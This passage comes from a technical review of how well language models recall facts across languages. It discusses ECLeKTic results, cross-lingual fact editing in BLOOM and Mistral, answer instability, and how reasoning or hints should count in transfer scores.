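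Surprisingly, the model did slightly better when it chose the language itself than when the prompt named the right one. The benefit probably came from thinking about the subject, because accuracy was only about 50% when the model chose without first considering the fact's origin. One question in Italian asks where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model reasoned in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, a natural guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it could choose the language, it inferred from his name that Spanish was the most likely one and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

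The same method raised accuracy by about 16 points on facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. A model can evidently fail to recall a fact even when it has probably read it in the language of the question. A language barrier doesn't explain this access problem, and some failures on ECLeKTic may be of the same kind.

At least one of the 13 attempts was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 59.3% when the model had to settle on one answer. The figure was still 71.6% when the model did all its thinking in the question's language. Guessing inflates these figures, so they may overstate how many facts the model can reach from any language. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would succeed at least once in 13 independent attempts about 49% of the time. Diskind and colleagues acknowledge that chance could inflate these upper limits.

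Kang and Kim found smaller gains in a related test. They translated Chinese, Korean and Arabic exam questions into English and told four models to think in the original language but answer in English. Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 67.6% to 69.3% on the translated Korean questions, still below the 78.1% it scored on the originals. Telling the model to think in Korean was therefore not equivalent to asking it in Korean, though part of the remaining gap may come from the machine translation of the questions.

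### Editing one language and asking in another

Hints and thinking can show whether a model can reach a fact, but not whether two languages use the same stored copy of it. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) by changing facts in the model's weights. For example, if a model correctly gave Alan Turing's birthplace in English and Italian, they would edit it to give a false city in English, then ask in Italian to see whether it gave the same false city.

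They compared two shares for each pair of languages $A$ and $B$:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{|K_A \cap K_B|}{|K_A|}, \qquad SR(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}.$$

$K_A$ and $K_B$ are the sets of facts the model answers correctly in languages $A$ and $B$. $E_A$ is the set of facts that an edit in $A$ successfully changes, and $E_B$ is the set for which the model then gives the same false answer in $B$. $C$ therefore measures the consistency of correct answers across the two languages, and $SR$ measures sharing between them.

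In BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged only 8.4%. Languages with the same script shared much more. In Mistral, which was designed mainly for English, consistency averaged 54.7% and sharing averaged 37.6% between languages with the same script. Three editing methods gave similar patterns.

This is the most direct evidence here for separate storage, but it is weaker evidence about failed transfer. The facts came from Wikidata entries with names in at least 8 of the 13 languages, so a model could easily have learned many of them in more than one language. A model that stores two copies of such a fact might still be able to recall in Korean a fact it learned only in German.

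The 8.4% could also understate sharing if some edits changed only how the model retrieves a shared copy of a fact in one language. Goldman and colleagues likewise describe editing methods as far from perfect. Gaber and colleagues' pre-training experiments are better evidence that facts seen in one language are learned separately, although their models were also small by current standards.

Ifergan and colleagues also found that four models answered an average of 42.5% of facts correctly in at least one of 13 languages, compared with 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in an average one. So even in its best language, a model often missed facts it could produce in another. However, a model has many more chances to guess correctly across 13 languages than in one, and the comparison doesn't show whether better access or shared storage would close the gap.

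### Unstable answers

Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the gap between languages comes from answers that vary more in the target language. In their account, the probability that a model gives answer $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is how strongly the model favours that answer and $\alpha$ is how decisive it is. An error is "biased" if the favourite answer differs between the two languages. It is "unbiased" if the ranking stays the same and only $\alpha$ is lower in the target language.

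Suppose that in German a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. If $\alpha$ is half as large in Korean, the right answer falls to about 59% and the wrong ones rise to about 21% each. A user who asks once in Korean would often get a wrong answer, although the right one is still the most likely. With enough attempts, the most common answer would be correct in both languages. If a wrong answer were the most likely one in Korean, taking the most common of many answers would only make the error more consistent.

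To test this, the researchers collected ten answers per question from each of five models. As they combined more answers, the averages in the source and target languages became more similar. They estimated that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions had unbiased errors. Some of the remaining questions were faulty. For example, the Chinese version of a question about the festival "Rock Basement" used a name closer to "Rock Cellar", and models answered correctly when given the original name.

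The 90% figure is probably too high. Averages of ten answers will be closer together than single answers even when the two languages favour different answers, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence that they favour the same one. The estimate depends on how close the averages end up, which is measured by converting the answers to lists of numbers. Two sentences that differ only in a year could have almost identical lists.

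Piratla and colleagues therefore used exact match to check the questions that ask for a year. When they combined ten answers, three of four models showed no significant difference in accuracy between source and target languages. This is better evidence, although a test with roughly 70 questions could miss a moderate difference.

One of these questions asks when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharati was founded, and the correct answer is 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. But a model could also average close to the right year with only the information that the organisation is modern. An accurate average also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, since the model gave 1986 every time when the randomness in its answers was turned off. Piratla and colleagues attribute this result to a side effect of that setting.

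They also found that a model's answers agreed across languages more often when its answers in the source language were more consistent. Their account predicts this, but leakage would produce the same pattern, because a well-known fact is likely to be both firmly learned in the source language and present in other languages.

Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's target-language accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%, and GPT-5's from 58.6% to 62.5%. The researchers left out translations in the source language's script so that the prompt wouldn't reveal the original spelling. They regard the gains as further support for unbiased error. But seeing several spellings of a name could also help a model recognise it, in which case the gains would reflect better access to the fact.

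The results for years make a reasonable case that instability accounts for many failures in large models, but they don't rule out that an access problem could cause that instability. If a Korean spelling only weakly brings up a German fact, the model might well recall the fact on some attempts and guess on others. Piratla and colleagues leave the cause of the extra variation open.

### Counting recall after a hint or long reasoning

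Goldman and colleagues define knowledge transfer without specifying how quickly a model must retrieve the fact or how much help it may get. This matters because Gemini 2.5 Flash transferred far fewer facts without reasoning than with it in Bajpai and colleagues' tests.

Reasoning should count when the model starts from the question alone. Whatever it writes before answering comes from its own weights, and the user in Seoul gets the answer without having to know where it came from. Reasoning should still count if the model switches languages, as some models did unprompted in Cheng and colleagues' games.

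One objection is that the model might work out the answer instead of remembering it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers some evidence against this for questions that need only one fact. It separates facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall directly. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of encoded facts that direct recall had missed, but only 5% to 15% of facts that weren't encoded. Some of the answers in the second group must be guesses or inferences, which is still a reason for caution.

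Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts it otherwise couldn't, even when the question requires no logical steps. But if the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't by default reason in the best way for recall, and that training can improve this. A transfer score obtained with reasoning therefore partly measures how well a model searches its memory, and a low score may improve without the model learning any new facts.

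An ordinary user may not have the hints an experimenter can give, such as the name of the source language, the original spelling or the article's title. Recall after such a hint shows that a fact is recoverable and helps diagnose a failure, but it shouldn't count as a success in the main score. By this rule, Diskind and colleagues' 53.1% counts because the model worked out the language itself, while the 51.0% doesn't because the prompt supplied it. Combining 13 attempts into one answer also counts, though it takes at least 13 times the effort. Finding the right answer somewhere among the 13 doesn't count, because picking it out requires someone who already knows it.

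The model needs the same allowance for reasoning and repeated attempts in the source language as in the target language. Otherwise, a model that reasons at length only in Korean could appear to transfer its German knowledge perfectly, even though it would have recalled many more facts in German with the same allowance.
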